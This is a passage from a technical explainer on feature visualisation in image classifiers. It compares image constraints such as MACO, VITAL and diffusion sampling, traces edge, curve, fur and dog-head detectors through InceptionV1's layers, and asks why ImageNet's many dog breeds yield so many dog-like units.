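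Colours need similar treatment because the red, green and blue values in a photograph mostly rise and fall together. The method measures these correlations in the training photographs and has the loop adjust three uncorrelated mixtures of red, green and blue instead of the original values. This makes it easier for the loop to change brightness than to produce garish colours.

Unlike a penalty, this change of variables doesn't alter which image gives the highest possible activation, only which images the loop reaches first. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. The pictures kept improving with more steps, which suggests that the search was slow, but the change of variables reduced fine noise even with all other constraints switched off.

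Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get a similar effect without Fourier transforms. They build the image from layers of every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(P_r))

P_r is the layer of width r, and tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The loop adjusts all the layers at once. The gradient for one coarse pixel is the sum of the gradients over the area it covers, so gradients for a broad change in brightness add up, while those for a checkerboard cancel out.

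Fort and Whitaker tested this on CLIP, a family of networks that match images with captions. Optimising the pixels directly produced adversarial noise. Using random shifts, added noise and three CLIP models at once gave some structure, and adding the layers produced recognisable scenes after only 100 steps. They used no image generator. The style of the pictures came partly from prompts such as "volumetric lighting", which they added to the objective. They subtracted other prompts to keep out written words.

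### Fixing the strength of every wave

The Fourier method works well on InceptionV1 but less well on deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to make pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer. The pictures had far more energy in fine waves than photographs do. The scale w slows the growth of those waves but doesn't cap it, so they still become large if the gradient keeps increasing them.

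Their own method, MACO, turns the preference into a rule. A wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the loop change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases. Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognise objects mainly from the phases. At each step the method also adds a little noise and cuts out a random crop of the image, a quarter of it on average. It ran for 256 steps.

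MACO did better than the Fourier method on all the paper's measures. For pictures made from a ResNetV2, six other classifiers named the intended class between 82% and 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier pictures. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the activations for generated images are from those for real ones, improved only slightly on that network, from 318 to 313, and more on a transformer called FlexiViT, from 250 to 231.

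In a separate test on FlexiViT, removing the random crops and the noise raised the average class score from about 5 to nearly 12. It also raised the FID from 208 to 325, which means the images that activated the network more strongly looked less natural.

Combined with random phases, the average magnitudes produce only cloudy blotches, so the outline of a dog in a MACO picture has to come from the network under study. But the constraint also fixes the overall balance of coarse and fine detail, which is a poor fit for a unit that responds to an even surface or a dense mesh. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some informative pictures may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

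### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the picture until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a chosen set of real images, instead of searching for the highest activation. For a class, the reference images are random photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of real photographs that activate the unit most.

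Suppose a channel has the activations 0, 5, 1 and 4 at four positions in the picture, and the reference values are 0, 0, 1 and 3. VITAL pairs them by rank. The 5 gets a target of 3, the 4 a target of 1, and the other two a target of 0, so the average squared gap is (4 + 9 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 3.5. The loop reduces that gap. Because only rank matters, an ear can form anywhere in the picture, but 20 ears would produce too many high values, so the method avoids the repeated patterns common in other pictures.

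Reference images also contain things that don't matter to the unit. For example, photographs that activate an ear detector may all show grass. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. It also penalises total variation and large pixel values.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion, which uses activation statistics as VITAL does but also maximises the class score. They made class pictures from five networks trained on ImageNet and counted how often each network assigned its own pictures to the intended class. They also used a CLIP model to classify both the pictures and real photographs.

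| Network | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | VITAL, judged by CLIP | Photographs, judged by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.1% | 66.1% | – | 100.0% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 100% | 99.9% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 44.3% | – | 99.8% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 24.9% | – | 89.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

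CLIP recognised at most 18% of the Fourier and MACO pictures and at most 30% of the DeepInversion pictures. MACO's low figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where other classifiers recognised most of its ResNetV2 pictures. The two studies used different networks, and Görgün and colleagues made the MACO pictures at 224 pixels, while Fel and colleagues made theirs at 512. Either difference may have contributed to the lower figures.

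VITAL's own results are stronger evidence that its pictures are recognisable than of what the network had learned. On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised the pictures slightly more often than real photographs, as one would expect from a method that averages over many examples of a class. When Görgün and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer's activations for five dog breeds, only VITAL's pictures consistently fell in the middle of the right breed's cluster, while the Fourier pictures gathered at one point far from any real dog. But VITAL had copied its activation statistics from photographs of the breed, so this result partly follows from the method.

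For VITAL's matching to produce a dog in a picture of a dog class, the network must carry some information about dogs, but the reference photographs determine which of the dog's features appear. If every photograph shows a collar, the picture may well include one even if the class score hardly depends on it.

### Searching among realistic images

The strongest constraints use a generative model, a second network trained to produce realistic images. The model turns a short list of numbers, v, into an image G(v), and the loop changes v to maximise f(G(v)). Every candidate then looks more or less like a photograph. But a unit that responds to dark round spots might yield a dog with dark eyes just because the generator's training photographs contained many dogs. Both *Feature Visualization* and Fel and colleagues warn that the contributions of the two networks are hard to tell apart.

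Zhou and colleagues at least make the generator's role explicit. The distribution from which they propose to draw images is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

As before, p(x) is how common image x is among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. The probability of drawing x is q(x), and ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose there are only three kinds of image:

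| Image | p | s | q when β = 1 | q when β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wall | 90% | 0 | 42.6% | 2.5% |
| Furry blanket | 9% | 2 | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| Dog | 1% | 4 | 25.9% | 83.7% |

A search for the maximum would return only the dog. The distribution also contains the blanket, which suggests that fur alone activates the feature to some extent.

The formula gives the distribution q that is closest to p among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level. Distance here is the average of log(q/p) under q. Subtracting β times the average activation from this distance and setting the derivative to zero gives log(q/p) = βs plus a constant, which is the formula above.

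Zhou and colleagues sample images from q with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step their sampler, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image, computes how to increase the feature's activation on it, and nudges the unfinished image in that direction. They tested it on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a 2025 vision model trained without labels, using features from a sparse autoencoder variant.

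On 100 random features, they tuned each method to reach a similar activation and scored the images with two automatic quality measures. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer, which steers an image generator through text prompts. On NRQM, EnergyDPS scored 6.78, compared with 6.75 for DiffExplainer and 4.49 for MACO. Both measures rate how good an image looks without reference to the feature, and a method built on a diffusion model should do well on them.

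Another of their experiments is more informative about where a dog might come from. They steered EnergyDPS with a text prompt as well as the feature, and increased the prompt's influence across four images. The match with the prompt rose from 4 to 41 and the content of the images changed considerably, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Images that activate a feature about equally can therefore show different things, in this case because of the prompt.

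Even without a prompt, Zhou and colleagues accept, the diffusion model may favour natural-looking scenes and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

All the methods so far constrain the picture. The alternative is to change how the network learns, so that noise no longer activates it so easily. Adversarial training does this by looking for the most harmful small change to each training photograph and then adjusting the weights to reduce the error on the changed version:

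minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the error, θ the weights, y the correct label, δ the change and ε its largest permitted size. For a linear score w · x, the worst change of size ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖. Every nonzero weight increases this drop, so training tends to remove weights on faint pixel patterns that add little to accuracy.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training. Most of their experiments used nine broad groups of ImageNet categories, including "dog", which combines 118 categories, and "cat", which combines five. Starting from noise or random photographs, they adjusted the image to maximise the activation of single units in the last hidden layer, with no penalty, blurring or random shifts. The standard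 network gave meaningless patterns that often resembled the starting image. The adversarially trained network gave recognisable features, and each unit produced the same feature from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the unit most also contained that feature.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, made whole animals and objects by maximising class probabilities in such networks. They drew each starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the intended class, rather than from plain noise, so the seed for a dog category already had the typical colours and rough layout of those photographs. The network behind their ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate. The pictures scored higher than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on a measure that rewards confident classification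 (259 against 233), but much worse on FID (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to raise other classifiers' confidence too.

Salvatore and colleagues compared networks by the share of test images they still classified correctly under attack. At 43%, pictures made from noise were still unrecognisable. At 60%, a dog and a horse appeared, and at 71% a deer did too, but the other classes mostly still looked like noise. Recognisable animals therefore emerged from noise only for some classes in some networks. Even the best networks accepted images that varied in about 250 directions on average, far more than photographs do.

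Later work has mostly used these networks for other tasks. According to *MAGIC* (2022), a classifier trained to resist only very small changes keeps high accuracy and still has gradients structured enough to make images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) extends the result to CLIP. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), images made from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were easier for other networks to classify than those made from a standard one. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses an adversarially trained classifier to steer a diffusion model, and *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on such networks because they suppress fine detail that people don't notice.

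When an adversarially trained network yields a dog from plain noise, the dog can't have come from a constraint on the picture. But adversarial training changes which features a network learns, so the dog may not be a feature of a standard network with the same design, and these pictures can't stand in for pictures made from InceptionV1. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee that the features are sensible. One of Santurkar and colleagues' classifiers, trained to tell horses from zebras, apparently associated horses with blue sky.

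### Choosing a constraint

| Purpose | Suitable constraint | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the exact pattern and position an early unit needs | A light penalty, without random shifts | Leftover noise |
| Seeing what a unit in InceptionV1 responds to | Fourier space, decorrelated colours and small random transformations | Blurring of exact positions and angles |
| Studying a deeper network or a transformer | MACO | A fixed balance of coarse and fine detail |
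| Showing readers a recognisable picture of a class | VITAL | Details copied from the reference photographs |
| Showing the range of natural images that activate a feature | EnergyDPS | Natural-looking content that the feature doesn't need |
| Getting readable features with almost no constraint on the picture | An adversarially trained network | Conclusions that don't apply to standard networks |

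For dog-like and cat-like units in InceptionV1, the second row is the sensible default because nothing in it favours animals. If the image is still unclear, a stronger constraint can be tried, preferably with both images and their activations shown side by side.

Two control runs help show where a dog in the image comes from. The first keeps the constraint but targets a unit that detects something else, such as car wheels. If dogs still appear, they probably come from the constraint. The second keeps the target but uses a copy of the network with random weights, which has learned nothing about dogs. For VITAL, a third control replaces the reference photographs with ones that contain no dogs but still activate the unit, to see which parts of the animal remain.

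## What the pictures show at each layer

With the mild constraints that suit InceptionV1, noise becomes stripes and colour contrasts in the first layer, and parting fur and small, crude heads by the fifth layer.

| Layer | Units | Receptive field (pixels) | What noise turns into |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 | Edges at one angle, contrasts between two colours |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 | Edges whose exact position matters less |
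| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 | Lines, corners, tiny curves, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | up to 59 | Larger curves, small circles, the first eyes, fur precursors |
| mixed3b | 480 | up to 91 | Object boundaries, spirals, parting fur, crude small heads |

Researchers made this inventory by sorting all 1,056 units into families, using feature visualisation, dataset examples and the weights between layers. They suspect some families are real groupings, but they call many others categories of convenience or have little confidence in them. They studied a few units for months and many others for only a few minutes.

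### Edges, lines and textures

Most units in conv2d0 are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter is a small set of stripes that fades out with distance from its centre:

g(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

Here u is the distance from the centre across the stripes, and v is the distance along them. λ is the width of one light and dark pair, φ sets where the light stripes fall, and σ sets how quickly they fade. A patch seven pixels wide has room for only a stripe or two, so the filter mostly detects edges. A colour-contrast detector responds where one colour meets a roughly opposite one, such as blue next to yellow.

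Both kinds of first-layer unit look messier in InceptionV1 than in other networks. The error signal probably reached the first layer only weakly during training, because the network predates batch normalisation and Adam, two techniques that make deep networks easier to train. Optimising the image better wouldn't make these pictures cleaner, since the patch that most strongly activates a first-layer unit is its kernel.

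Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, so that one responds to light on the left and dark on the right, and the other to the reverse. If a patch gives one filter a total of s, it gives its partner −s. Leaving biases aside, a unit in conv2d1 that adds the two after ReLU gets

max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|

An edge with s = 5 and its reverse with s = −5 both give 5, and a blank wall gives 0, so the unit detects an edge whichever side is dark. Neuroscientists found cells with this property in the visual cortex and named them complex cells, which is why these units are called complex Gabors. The kernels in conv2d1 are 1 × 1 and can't combine neighbouring positions, but the pooling layer beneath them lets the edge move by a few pixels. Two runs from noise can therefore place the light and dark bands differently and still activate the unit about equally.

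The 3 × 3 kernels of conv2d2 can join short edges. About a quarter of its 192 units respond to a single longer line rather than to a set of stripes. Others respond to corners, to lines that spread apart or to tiny curves, and one responds to a tiny circle. The short edges that make up each shape are still visible in the pictures. Most of these units also respond moderately to an incomplete version of their shape, so a line detector reacts somewhat to a curve that touches its line. The curve detectors also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way.

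Many of the other units in conv2d2 respond to colours and textures, such as cross-hatching, fine grain or a spot of one colour surrounded by another. A few respond when the texture on one side of their patch differs from the texture on the other.

### Curves, circles and the first eyes

The receptive field triples in width between conv2d2 and mixed3a, and the variety of features grows sharply. Some mixed3a units respond to triangles, although later layers seem to use many of these just as detectors of several edges at once. Others respond to the absence of colour. Nearly all of their large weights are negative connections to colour detectors in the layer below, so any strong colour switches them off. Some ImageNet photographs are black and white, so these units may help the network recognise categories in which such photographs are common.

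High-low frequency detectors, a less obvious family, respond to fine detail on one side of the patch and smooth areas on the other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe them as one of several ways to find the edge of an object, especially against an out-of-focus background. The article *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the contrast between the two sides remained even when the optimisation included a diversity term to make the pictures differ.

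The small circle detectors in mixed3a show how a network builds a shape from simpler ones. Their main inputs are the tiny curve detectors of conv2d2 and that layer's one circle detector. A simplified version needs only four curve detectors, for the top, right, bottom and left arcs of a circle. Give each a weight of 1 at the place where its arc belongs and a weight of −1 to the detector for the opposite arc at the same place. Then add a bias of −2:

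- A complete circle scores 4 − 2 = 2.
- Three of the four arcs score 3 − 2 = 1.
- A single arc scores 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.
- Four arcs in the right places but facing outwards score −4 − 2 = −6, which also becomes 0.

The weights also explain why noise turns into a circle. Before ReLU, the gradient of the unit's total with respect to each activation in the layer below is the weight connecting that activation to the unit. Backpropagation therefore strengthens the top arc above the centre and the left arc to its left, and weakens arcs that face the wrong way. The layer's first eye detectors form from early curves and circles in much the same way. Neighbouring positions in the kernel's grid are 8 pixels apart here, so arcs one step from the centre would outline a circle about 16 pixels wide, roughly the size of an eye in a close-up of a dog.

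Olah and colleagues found the same arrangement in the real weights between early curve detectors and the larger ones in mixed3b. When two detectors have the same orientation, the 5 × 5 grid of weights between them contains a curve of positive values surrounded by small negative or zero ones. When the orientations are opposite, the values along the curve are negative. These grids are slightly idealised because they ignore a ReLU. The network first compresses the channels with a 1 × 1 kernel, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together as if there were no ReLU between them.

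### Boundaries, fur and small heads

The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. A full circle of that size would be 120 pixels across, but each unit covers at most 91 pixels, enough for an arc of about 99 degrees. In their pictures, the two sides of the curve have bright, contrasting colours, because the units respond more strongly when the colour changes at the edge. Short lines also stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. These lines may reflect wheel spokes and clock marks in the training photographs, or they may just be a side effect of how the network builds curves.

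Each curve detector prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle except for a few gaps. Units that respond to curves in two orientations help fill these gaps. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports that earlier work with sparse autoencoders also recovered curve detectors missing from the inventory of single units. A list of a layer's units therefore leaves out some of its features.

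Other mixed3b units combine curves into spirals, S-shapes and more elaborate circles. The boundary detectors combine several cues, including changes in colour and the high-low frequency contrasts from mixed3a, although at first glance they look like ordinary edge or curve detectors. They respond to a change in either direction, so it hardly matters which side is blurred.

Another family responds to fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head. Its inputs are the fur precursors in mixed3a, which respond to furry texture. The weights place them so that the strokes converge. For a simplified version, take one precursor for strokes that lean right (/) and one for strokes that lean left (\). In the left half of the patch, give the right-leaning precursor a weight of 1 and the left-leaning one −1, and swap the weights in the right half:

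| Fur in the patch | Left half | Right half | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning right throughout | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Leaning left throughout | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meeting at the top (/ \\) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meeting at the bottom (\\ /) | −1 | −1 | 0 |

All four patches contain the same amount of fur, but only one activates the unit. Starting from noise, the loop would draw right-leaning strokes on the left and left-leaning strokes on the right, and the result would look like a parting. It would be easy to mistake for the top of an animal's head, although these weights don't require a head.

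The most animal-like units in mixed3b are crude detectors for very small heads. One unit responds to whiskers that point left. Some seem to be early stages of a detector for a particular body part but still respond to many other things, and many others are hard to describe.

### Why parts come before whole animals

The usual objective for one unit is its average activation over all positions, and each activation depends only on the pixels in one patch. If two pixels are further apart than the width of the receptive field, no patch contains both. The best value for one then has no direct bearing on the best value for the other:

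∂²f / ∂x_i ∂x_j = 0

Here f is the average activation before any penalty, and x_i and x_j are the two pixel values. A picture for a conv2d2 unit can repeat its pattern a dozen times across the image, but the objective does not reward placing an eye 50 pixels above a nose.

If a dog's head is 112 pixels wide, with eyes 14 pixels wide and 50 pixels apart from centre to centre, the patch of a conv2d2 unit covers one eye. A mixed3a unit can cover an eye and the fur around it, but not both eyes in full, since together they span 64 pixels. A mixed3b unit could cover both eyes and perhaps the nose, but not the ears or the outline of the head. A smaller head would fit in a mixed3b unit's patch, but the first eye detectors are in the layer directly below, so the network has few steps in which to assemble a detailed face.

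From mixed4a onwards, units combine these parts into objects and animals, including the dog heads DeepDream is known for. Some mixed4a units still look like curve detectors, but one of them responds to the rims of cups and pans viewed at an angle. Bozoukov trained sparse autoencoders on mixed4a to mixed4e and found complex geometric shapes in one branch of mixed4a, animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b, a mixture of poses and general animal features in mixed4c, and features for particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. In one example, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. These are selected examples, and Bozoukov found many of the pictures too abstract to interpret without dataset examples. Pictures from early layers usually show a pattern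 that can be described by its shape, colour or texture, while many from later layers make sense only to someone who already knows the object.

### The same features in other convolutional networks

Gabor filters and colour contrasts appear in the first layer of nearly every network trained on photographs. After training, the first layer's sensitivity to coarse and fine stripes is also very similar across network designs, training sets and random starting weights, and very different from what it was before training.

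There is less evidence for the later layers. Olah and colleagues show curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four networks: InceptionV1, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 and AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers. They also saw some of these low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places, so these features don't depend on ImageNet's many animals. They suspect that similar features form in most vision networks but call their evidence anecdotal.

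Similar activations alone would not show that units in different networks detect the same feature. Olah and colleagues point out that a fur detector and a dog-body detector can have highly correlated activations because fur and dogs' bodies usually occur together. A convincing comparison would also have to show that each network builds the feature from similar parts with similar weights.

Zhu and Cangelosi ran the loop on the hidden layers of MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, for 1,000 steps per picture. Blocks 1 to 3 produced edges and fine textures, blocks 5 to 8 produced honeycombs, grids and spirals, and blocks 9 to 12 produced fur, eyes and shapes that resemble animals or flowers. In ResNet50V2, the deeper layers produced more coherent shapes and object parts. Some of the grids and checkerboards may come from kernels that skip positions rather than from learned features.

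The receptive field formula gives widths of 7, 11 and 19 pixels for MobileNet's first three blocks, the same as for InceptionV1's first three layers, and the pictures are broadly similar too. But fur and eyes appear in MobileNet blocks with receptive fields of 155 pixels or more, while InceptionV1 has units for them at 59 and 91 pixels. The receptive field limits what a unit can detect but doesn't determine the layer at which a feature appears. Zhu and Cangelosi show only some channels, so MobileNet may have earlier fur detectors that their pictures don't include.

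### Early layers in vision transformers

Vision transformers lack the gradual growth in receptive field that explains much about InceptionV1. The common ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and represents each by 768 numbers. In every layer, a step called attention lets each patch draw on information from all the others, so in principle a whole animal could influence even the first layer.

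ViT-B/16 represents each patch of an image with 768 numbers. Zhu and Cangelosi treated each number as a unit and combined its values over all patches. Layers 1 and 2 produced simple patterns of dots, lines and stripes that resembled fabric. The patterns grew more structured in layers 3 and 4, and by layer 5 they extended across the image but were hard to interpret.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studied features found by sparse autoencoders instead of single units, and used real image patches instead of optimised pictures to show what they respond to. It labelled about 6,600 features by hand, across all layers of three transformers. Colours and lines dominated the early layers, and objects became more common in later ones. The second layer of the standard transformer contained curve detectors that together covered every angle, much like those in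 InceptionV1. A feature in a middle layer responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

The early features also reflected the grid of patches. One responded to an L-shaped corner when the corner lay inside a single patch, but not when it was split between patches. A convolutional network has no such fixed borders, because its kernels move across the image in small steps. Other features responded to a particular row, column or patch, regardless of the image content there.

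Sixteen non-experts rated a sample of the features and, in every layer, found them easier to interpret than the network's single units. This suggests that transformer pictures are hard to read partly because of what researchers choose to visualise. A picture for one of the 768 numbers may mix several features that a sparse autoencoder would separate.

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) used predictions rather than pictures to test where information about object boundaries is easiest to read in ViT-B/16. For each layer, Sanghavi trained a linear formula to predict whether an object boundary crossed an image patch, using the 768 numbers that represent the patch at that layer. Sanghavi scored the predictions by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.34 for random guessing on these test images.

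| Layer | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any attention) | 0.456 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 |

Most of the improvement came in the first three layers, and by the last layer the trained network had lost nearly all its advantage over the random one. The random network's score of about 0.60 is well above guessing, so even an untrained network preserves some information about boundaries. The gap of 0.23 between the two networks at layers 5 and 6 is therefore a better estimate of what the trained network learned than its score alone.

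Sanghavi also concludes that information about depth peaks at layer 8, two or three layers after information about boundaries. But the average error in predicted distance was 87.5 centimetres at both layer 5 and layer 8, so the evidence for a later peak is weak. And even if a formula can be used to predict boundaries from a layer, that doesn't show that any single feature there detects them.

### What an untrained network gives

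Pictures from a network with random weights show what the design and the optimisation produce by themselves. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) proves a theorem about this for one simple design, a unit that slides a single filter over a patch, squares the outputs and adds them up. That sum is the DeepDream objective for one channel, except that it leaves out the ReLU.

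They proved that the image that activates such a unit most is a regular pattern of stripes, even if the filter is random. If the filter wraps around at the edges of the patch, the unit's activation is, up to a constant factor,

Σ |F(k)|² · |X(k)|²

where F(k) is the strength of wave k in the filter and X(k) its strength in the image. The total of |X(k)|² is fixed, so the best image puts everything into the wave with the largest |F(k)|. Suppose a filter contains three waves with strengths of 3, 2 and 1. An image with all its energy in the strongest wave scores 9, and one that divides its energy equally scores (9 + 4 + 1) / 3, or about 4.7.

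The result assumes that the strongest wave isn't uniform brightness. If it were, the best image would be blank. For a filter that doesn't wrap around, stripes are nearly the best image, and they get closer to the best as the patch grows. An earlier gradient search on random networks often found the same stripes. A striped picture is therefore weak evidence of learning, though the theorem covers only one layer and doesn't rule out more complex patterns in deeper random networks.

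Even without training, a deeper network can have some outputs that respond more to faces than to other images. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and looked for such outputs in its fifth convolutional layer, comparing faces with hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They counted each channel at each position separately, which gave 43,264 candidates. On average about 250 (0.58%) passed, compared with about 43 expected by chance at their threshold of one in a thousand. In the first two layers, fewer than 0.05% passed.

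Baek and colleagues then made a preferred image for each of these outputs without following a gradient. They showed the network 2,500 images of light and dark blobs, added the images together, weighting each by the response it produced, and repeated this 100 times. The resulting images had a face-like layout. A second method also produced faces, but it used an image generator trained on ImageNet, so the faces could have come from the generator.

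These pictures show that random weights can produce a vaguely face-like image if one searches through enough candidates. They don't show that an untrained network has a face detector comparable to a trained one, because Baek and colleagues selected the outputs for their response to faces, and a rough face needs little more than dark and light areas in the right places. A legible picture of fur with a parting would be harder to explain as the result of such a search, especially if several units gave the same pattern at different angles.

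A fair control for InceptionV1 would change only the weights and compare all the pictures from a layer, or a random sample of them, with those from the trained network. Choosing the most fur-like of 480 random pictures would repeat the selection in Baek and colleagues' study. Methods that copy activation statistics from a photograph are also unsuitable, because even an untrained VGG network can reproduce photographs and textures convincingly when given a real image to match.

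## Dog-like features and why there are so many

Many units in the middle layers of InceptionV1 respond to dogs or parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one group of these units through four layers by reading the weights between them. The group ends in units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

### How the network builds a dog head detector

The easiest way to combine eyes, snouts, fur and tongues into a dog-head detector would be to ignore their positions. A unit that added up the activations of eye, snout and fur detectors would respond to a dog's head in any pose, but it would respond as strongly to the same parts jumbled together with the snout above the eyes.

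InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing heads in two mirrored pathways that span three layers. Negative weights between the pathways make evidence for a head facing one way count against a head facing the other way. Units at the end add up the two pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way.

A simplified version needs only two numbers. Let L be the evidence for a left-facing head at some position and R the evidence for a right-facing one. If each pathway subtracts the other in full, the final unit's activation is

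max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L) = |L − R|

| Image patch | L | R | Two pathways | Plain sum, L + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Parts of both, mixed together | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| No dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture, which matches no single dog, gets the highest score from the plain sum and zero from the two pathways. The real weights are less tidy, and Olah and colleagues say only that the circuit has some properties of an "exclusive or", a logical operation that accepts either of two cases but not both.

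The weights also depend on position. In units that respond to a head with a neck, the head contributes to the response only when it is on the correct side. In the final units, left-facing and right-facing heads contribute over areas that extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout is at the same point either way. Most jumbled arrangements of dog parts would not meet these conditions.

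Parts of a head can also influence the later head detectors more directly, without passing through the left and right units. A scrambled head might therefore still produce some response, and it is unclear how much of the final activation comes through each route. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights. Bozoukov's separate features for left-facing and right-facing animals give the account some independent support.

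The image generated from noise for one of these head units shows parts that are clearly a dog's, arranged in an impossible geometry. The unit's tolerance probably explains this. The channel objective rewards a head at every position, facing either direction, and does not require neighbouring heads to belong to separate, complete animals.

### A fur detector that looks like a dog's head

Unit 143 of mixed4a seems to respond mostly to furry texture, and isn't the simpler dog head detector it resembles. In *Feature Visualization*, a single run from noise gives a picture with two eyes and edges that curve only downwards, much like the top of a dog's head. When the optimisation includes a diversity term, some of the pictures have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but they all still look furry.

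Stray details added by the diversity term can't explain this result, because the eyes disappeared.

Real photographs broadly confirmed the new interpretation. A photograph of a spoon strongly activated the unit because the spoon's colour and texture were close enough to those of dog fur. So the unit can activate strongly without eyes or a head. This one example doesn't show whether colour or texture mattered more, and it doesn't rule out that eyes raise the activation a little. Even a slight increase would be enough to make eyes appear in the first picture.

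Without the spoon, the photographs might have been as misleading as the single picture. In a collection with many dogs, most of the fur belongs to dogs, so the images that most strongly activate a fur detector and a dog detector can look much the same. A count of "dog units" therefore depends on how strict the test is.

### How the dogs got into ImageNet

Most of the dog categories in the ImageNet challenge date from 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the organisers replaced 90 of the 1,000 categories with dog breeds that year to test whether programs could make finer distinctions. That brought the total to 120 breeds, so there were presumably about 30 before. The categories were still the same when InceptionV1 was trained on them in 2014.

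Other counts differ slightly. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) gives 118 kinds of dog, and *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) gives 126 dog-related categories. The difference may come from how each paper treats wild dogs and other close relatives.

The collection has 1,281,167 training photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 in each category. If every dog breed had 1,300, dogs would make up 12.2% of the collection. The actual share is probably close to that, since the average category has 1,281.

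Nobody seems to have recorded why the organisers chose dogs over other animals. The 2012 challenge also included a side contest on 120 dog breeds, and a collection of breed photographs already existed, which may be the whole reason. A 2015 article from the art organisation Rhizome suggests that the organisers used dogs to make the challenge more appealing to the public. Hawranke and Scherffig, in *Hallucinating canines*, add that kennel clubs had already standardised the breeds, which makes them unusually easy to sort into categories.

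### Frequency and fine distinctions

The usual explanation for DeepDream's dogs is that the network was trained on so many photographs of them. Hertzmann's *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* puts their share of the photographs at 12% and treats this as the main cause. The other explanation is that the network had to tell similar breeds apart to match the labels, which takes many detectors. Hawranke and Scherffig give both reasons. They also say that five of the ten largest categories are dog breeds, with the Yorkshire terrier first, but their source is a forum post. Even if the ranking were right, it would mean little, because no category can be more than about 1.5% larger than the average.

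In ImageNet the two explanations are hard to separate, because every added breed brings its own photographs. The formula for the training error does separate them. For a photograph of a pug, the error is −log p(pug), where p(pug) is the probability that the network gives to the correct breed. If P(dog) is the total probability of all the breeds, then

−log p(pug) = −log P(dog) − log(p(pug) / P(dog))

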